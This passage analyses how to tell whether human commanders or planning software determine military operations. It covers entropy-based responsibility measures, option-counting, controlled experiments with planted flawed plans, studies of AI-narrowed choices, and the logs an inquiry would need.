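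Ruling out everyone else does not prove that the remaining candidate was in command. General Enver Hadžihasanović led a Bosnian army corps that fought alongside a detachment of foreign volunteers. His trial judges reasoned partly that the detachment must have been under him because no other authority controlled it. The appeal judges answered that a court cannot establish effective control "by process of elimination". The same caution applies to a force that software regroups. If the commander could not follow the units and the software's designers never foresaw the situation, the program was not necessarily in command, since perhaps nobody was for a time.

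## Tests that could tell command from control

Resolving the dispute over who commands requires direct evidence of whose choices change what the force does, and experiments can provide some. If two commanders give the same program very different orders and the force does the same thing both times, the choice of commander made no difference in that situation. If swapping the program leads to a different operation under the same order, the choice of program affected what the force did.

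Results like these cannot settle what "command" should mean. If an experiment showed that a program had determined every detail of an operation, Pigeau and McCann would still deny that it had commanded. Someone who thinks the commander is whoever determines the outcome would disagree with them, even though both sides agreed on all the facts. An experiment also cannot show who should answer for the result. Tests mainly provide evidence about whether the software's choices determine the outcome, and anyone who runs one should say beforehand which meaning of command they are using.

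### Measuring the human share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to put a number on the human contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among $N$ equally likely options has $\log_2 N$ bits. Their measure is

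$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is the resulting action, and $Y$ is everything the machine sensed, inferred and recommended. $H(Z)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the action over many occasions, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows $Y$. The human share is 0 if the observer can always predict the action from $Y$, and 1 if knowing $Y$ doesn't help at all. "Responsibility" here means causal contribution, not blame.

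Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for an imaginary weapon in a setting where one object in five is a target. A program classifies each object, and an operator with separate information makes the final decision on whether to attack. Even so, the operator's share falls below 20 percent when the program is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as good. A sensible operator follows such a program, so its output predicts nearly everything the operator does. The share is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or attacks unless the operator stops it. However, the model leaves out time, which is probably the main practical difference between the two.

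One of their results supports the defenders of human command. If the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, a rational operator relies less on the program. The operator's share can then rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, even with a program three times as good. So a mosaic commander who cares about something the objective function leaves out should have more influence than one whose aims it captures well, provided she knows about the mismatch.

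These calculations assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the program is. To see how real people behave, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A classification system marked each item with a red or green signal, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Half the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3 on a scale where 0 means guessing. The rest saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart and had a sensitivity of 1. Each student worked with two systems, one at each of these levels.

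| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly in one case. Students with the hard task kept nearly half the influence when they used the accurate system, because they overrated their own ability. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. A large human share can therefore mean the person is making the results worse, and a military that tried to maximize the human share might get worse decisions. The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured shares fairly closely, which is a reason to ask commanders to rate theirs.

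The formula also has a flaw that matters more for command than for factory work. It attributes to the human anything that the machine's output does not predict, so an operator who ignored the program and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise enters the joint system. Their formula also requires the people, the machine and the surroundings to behave in a statistically stable way over many trials. That is roughly true of a student sorting rectangles, but not of a commander who learns, gets tired and faces an enemy who adapts.

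### Counting what each choice rules out

Counting options applies the same idea to force packages. Suppose 1,000 packages are feasible for a task, all equally likely at the outset, and the program cuts them to three. This removes 8.4 of the roughly 10 bits of uncertainty. The commander then picks one of the three, without favouring any position on the list, and so removes the remaining 1.6 bits, or 16 percent of the total.

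A defender could object that this count starts too late, after she had already written the task order. Suppose a million packages were possible before she wrote it, and her instructions on place, timing and risk cut them to 1,000.

| Step | Options before and after | Bits removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's task order | 1,000,000 to 1,000 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Program's shortlist | 1,000 to 3 | 8.4 | 42% |
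| Commander's choice | 3 to 1 | 1.6 | 8% |

Her share is now 58 percent. If she always takes the top-ranked plan, her final choice adds nothing, because the program has in effect cut the list from 1,000 to one. Her share is then the 50 percent from her task order, or zero if the count starts at 1,000.

Douer and Meyer's formula would give 8 percent, not 58. It measures the uncertainty left for an observer who has seen the program's side, including the task order it received, and that is only 1.6 bits. To get 58 percent, one has to go through the decision in sequence and credit each step to whoever took it. That is a different calculation, though it suits the defenders' argument better, since they think people command through their instructions.

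Neither figure means much until someone justifies the starting set. Suppose each package uses two of ten identical drones. There are 45 possible pairs, so an analyst who listed every pair separately would start with 45,000 packages instead of 1,000. The commander's figure would fall from 16 percent to 10, even though her decision was the same.

Counting bits also ignores how much each choice matters. Deciding whether to attack at all involves at most one bit, while choosing among three plans that differ only in which drone carries the camera involves up to about 1.6 bits.

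A measure from traffic research makes the dependence on a starting point explicit. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, calculate how far one road user reduces another's options. Leaving aside technical adjustments, the score is

$$\frac{n_0 - n}{n_0}$$

where $n$ is the number of feasible moves the other road user has left, and $n_0$ is the number it would have had if the first one had made the expected move. In one of their simulated examples, a vehicle's move leaves another with five options instead of the six it would have had if the first had stayed still, a score of 0.17.

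The score for the commander's shortlist depends almost entirely on how many packages the program is expected to show her. If it should have passed on all 1,000, showing three gives a score of 0.997. If a human staff would also have shown her three, the score is 0. If the staff would have shown only two, the score is −0.5, meaning the program widened her options. Choosing the baseline therefore means judging what a commander is entitled to see. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the approach to groups, which would help where a trained model, a search method and a configuration setting each remove some options and together remove nearly all of them.

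### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can show whether a choice changed anything important, which counting cannot do. The experimenters must decide in advance what to compare, such as the targets attacked, the risk to civilians or whether the force stopped when its commander wanted it to. They should not rely on the program's own score, because the program may have been built to do well on it.

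| Test | Result that favours the view that software commands | Result that favours human command |
|---|---|---|
| Change the commander, keep the program | The force does much the same whoever gives the orders | Operations differ in ways that follow from the commanders' aims |
| Change the program, keep the task order | Targets or risks change with the program | Plans differ only in detail |
| Plant flawed or inferior plans | Commanders approve them as often as good ones | Commanders reject most of them and keep the good ones |
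| Withhold the ranking | Choices scatter, although commanders took the top plan when they could see it | Choices stay the same, for reasons the commanders can explain |
| Let commanders build a plan | They prefer plans that the shortlist never contained, or cannot build a workable one | Their plans resemble the shortlist, or they replace it when it is poor |

A test that changes only the commander can mislead. Ten commanders might do the same thing because the situation left one sensible course of action, in which case neither they nor the program had much to decide. A better test varies both the commander and the program. Suppose that with one program, commander A aims 10 percent of her strikes at the enemy's command network and commander B aims 20 percent, while with another program they aim 30 and 40 percent. Changing the program adds 20 percentage points and changing the commander adds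 10, so the program makes more difference. If instead the figure is 40 percent only when commander B uses the second program, and 10 percent in every other case, the extra 30 points require both and can't sensibly be divided between commander and program.

The result of the comparison also depends on which officers and programs are chosen. The software would probably look important if two officers from the same course used programs from rival companies, but it would look trivial if two officers with opposite ideas about the war used versions of the same program.

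The US Air Force may already have equipment that could run part of this test. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force's research laboratory built an "orchestrator", which lets several companies' applications run in one testing environment. The Air Force wants it mainly so it can buy tools quickly without depending on a single supplier, but researchers could also use it to send every application the same task order and compare the plans. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in an earlier DASH experiment, two companies' systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Two programs given the same situation and intent should roughly agree on which plans are best. If they don't, something else must also be affecting their rankings, and the commander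 would want to know what it is.

Planted plans can distinguish a careful officer from a careless one, which acceptance rates cannot do. A commander who rejects 80 percent of the planted plans and 10 percent of the sound ones is telling them apart, and her sensitivity is about 2.1 on the scale used for the students. A second commander who rejects half of each has a sensitivity of 0, even though she vetoes more plans than the first.

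Without planting flawed plans, evidence would accumulate very slowly. If 3 percent of a program's plans are unsound, a headquarters would have to review about 670 plans to encounter 20 unsound ones. Even then, a commander who caught 16 of the 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent. In the game Wilcox and Metcalf describe, the flawed plan that anchored a War College team was an unplanned version of this test, with one plan and one team.

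Some planted plans should contain technical errors, such as an aircraft that runs out of fuel, and others should be technically sound but defeat the commander's purpose, like the attack on the bridge that was the garrison's only way out. A second program could catch the fuel problem, but rejecting the bridge plan requires knowing what the operation is for, so those rejections are better evidence of who is commanding. Officers who expect planted plans will probably look harder than usual, so the catch rate may be higher in an exercise than in war. Planting flawed plans during a real operation would be reckless, because a unit might carry one out before anyone withdrew it.

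Withholding the ranking shows how much the numbers beside the plans influence a commander's choice. Players in the mosaic wargames paid close attention to such a number. With three plans, someone choosing at random would pick the top-ranked one a third of the time. If commanders choose it 90 percent of the time when they see the scores and 35 percent when they don't, the scores explain most of their choices. But hiding the scores also removes information that commanders may have good reason to use. A more revealing test would show every commander the same plans but give the top score to a different plan in each group. If each group chose whichever plan had the top score, the commanders were not judging the plans.

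When commanders may build their own plan, it matters whether they do so before or after seeing the machine's options. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to spend time on a problem before they put it to an AI system. An experimenter could have half the commanders sketch a plan first and show the other half the program's shortlist immediately. If the commanders who sketched first approved different machine plans from the rest, the shortlist influences what commanders want as well as limiting what they can choose.

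### Experiments that narrow people's options

Researchers outside the military have put people in a position close to the mosaic commander's, choosing only from the options a program leaves them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a forest fire on a map of 100 squares. At each step, a player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire then spread at random to some of its neighbours. A trained program scored every burning square and greyed out those too far below the best score, so players could not select them. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how far below the best a square could score and still be available. At 0, players could normally choose only the top-scoring square, and at 1 they could choose any burning square.

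The best setting was around 0.1, which gave players rather little freedom. At that setting, they did about 30 percent better than players with a free choice and 2.3 percent better than the program alone.

The game measured performance by how many squares caught fire. The reported figures imply that for every 100 squares lost by unaided players, the program alone would lose about 72, and players choosing from its list would lose about 70. The program alone therefore achieved nearly all the improvement, and the players' choices added a small further gain. Counting bits would make the players' contribution look larger, because a player who chose evenly among three squares would remove 1.6 bits of uncertainty at every step, even if all three choices led to almost the same fire.

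The experiment supports Clark and colleagues' decision to stop players from writing their own plans, at least as a way to get better results. It is less informative about command, because the experimenters set a goal that the players and the program shared. A commander may contribute most when she disagrees with the program about the goal, and the game gave players no reason to disagree. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and say that other, real tasks need testing.

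Their method also raises a question about who sets the limits on human choice, because they designed an algorithm that finds the best setting from the players' results. A military that adopted it would have one program narrowing the commander's options and another deciding how narrow they should be.

Two of the same researchers, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, had already examined whether people should be free to go outside the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), experts classified images with the help of a list of likely labels. They did consistently better when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose any label. With a free choice, they sometimes found the right label when the list had left it out, but they more often got the answer wrong when the list contained it.

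This counts against the assumption that more freedom always improves human decisions. But unlike labeling an image, planning an operation often has no single correct answer. If a commander rejects all three plans because she wants to leave the garrison an escape route, nobody can check her decision against a correct one.

A restriction can also harm some people even when it improves the average result. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns cases in which an expert would have succeeded alone but fails because of the narrowed list. A commander is harmed in the same way when she is not allowed to choose a plan that she would have made herself and that would have worked. To find such cases, an investigator has to know which options the program removed.

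### The records an inquiry would need

Nobody can repeat a real battle with a different commander, so an inquiry would depend on what the headquarters kept.

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded options | Whether the program removed plans the commander would have preferred | There may be too many to keep, so somebody has to choose a sample |
| Changes to weights and limits | Whose priorities the plan reflected | A default that nobody changed may leave no entry |
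| Overrides and reruns | How often commanders used their power, and what changed when they did | A rerun out of curiosity looks like a rejection |
| Review times | Whether anyone had time to compare the plans | A plan can stay on a screen while the commander does something else |
| Changes to the configuration | Whether a setting came from the commander, her staff or the supplier | The name in the log may belong to someone who was following instructions |

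A headquarters could keep the fifty best plans that missed the shortlist and a random sample of the other discarded plans. Officers could later review them without knowing how the program had ranked them. If they regularly preferred a discarded plan to the one the force carried out, the shortlist had determined choices that the officers would have made differently.

The records would be most useful if they let an analyst run the program again. They would need to include the task order, the exact version of the software, the units in contact at the time, and any random numbers the search used. The analyst could then keep the morning's order but change the program, by using the previous month's version or doubling one weight, and see whether the same crews would have gone into the harbour.

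Investigators usually want to explain one strike rather than an average over hundreds. A single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy, as Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out. For such cases, they propose comparing the probabilities a person would have reached from different information:

$$\text{Resp}(x) = \frac{D(x, x_S)}{D(x, x_S) + D(x, x_H)}$$

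Here $x$ is the estimate that combines all the information, $x_S$ uses only what the system supplied, and $x_H$ uses only what the person observed. $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the program's information makes it 90 percent likely that a building is an enemy headquarters, while the commander's own information makes it 40 percent likely. If the two sources are independent and the odds were even to begin with, they combine to about 86 percent. Her share of that estimate is about 12 percent on the usual definition of the distance. An investigator needs the 40 percent to calculate this, and a log of button presses doesn't contain it, so the commander would have had to record her own estimate before she saw the program's.

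Douer and Meyer also rate how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. Their rating is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is how far the action's expected value falls short of the best available. In the example with four drones, attacking the command post instead of sending a second drone to the battery falls half a point short, which gives a rating of 0.61. If the planners had scored the targets out of 100 instead of 10, the same choice would fall 5 points short and rate 0.007. The rating therefore means little unless somebody can justify the scale, and a defence lawyer and a prosecutor would probably choose different scales.

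Some evidence from exercises is already public. Clark and colleagues explain how their wargames worked, and the U.S. Air Force has released figures on the speed and quality of the plans in its third DASH experiment, which was held at an unclassified site. The Air Force also collected data on operators' workload in its latest experiment, ExecutiveGov reports. Override rates and review times would be better evidence of who chose a plan than its speed or quality. The best-known figures from the war with Iran are counts of targets.

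Militaries have good reasons to keep much of the rest secret. An enemy could use discarded options to learn what a force could do and where it was short of units. It could also use the weights to decide which decoys to build, and review times to estimate how many simultaneous attacks might overwhelm a headquarters. Suppliers may also want to protect their search methods and training data. Secrecy can even leave gaps in the commander's own records, as when a supplier in the ACK marketplace hides its method.

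A military could publish, after a delay, how often commanders changed machine plans in exercises and how long they typically took, which would reveal less than the plans themselves. It could also let inspectors with security clearances check the figures against the logs. Outside researchers could start with unclassified experiments such as DASH, but the Air Force designed DASH so that successful tools can move to classified networks, where crews will use them in operations. After a few updates, the version on the classified network may behave differently from the one the researchers tested, and only people with access to it could repeat the tests.
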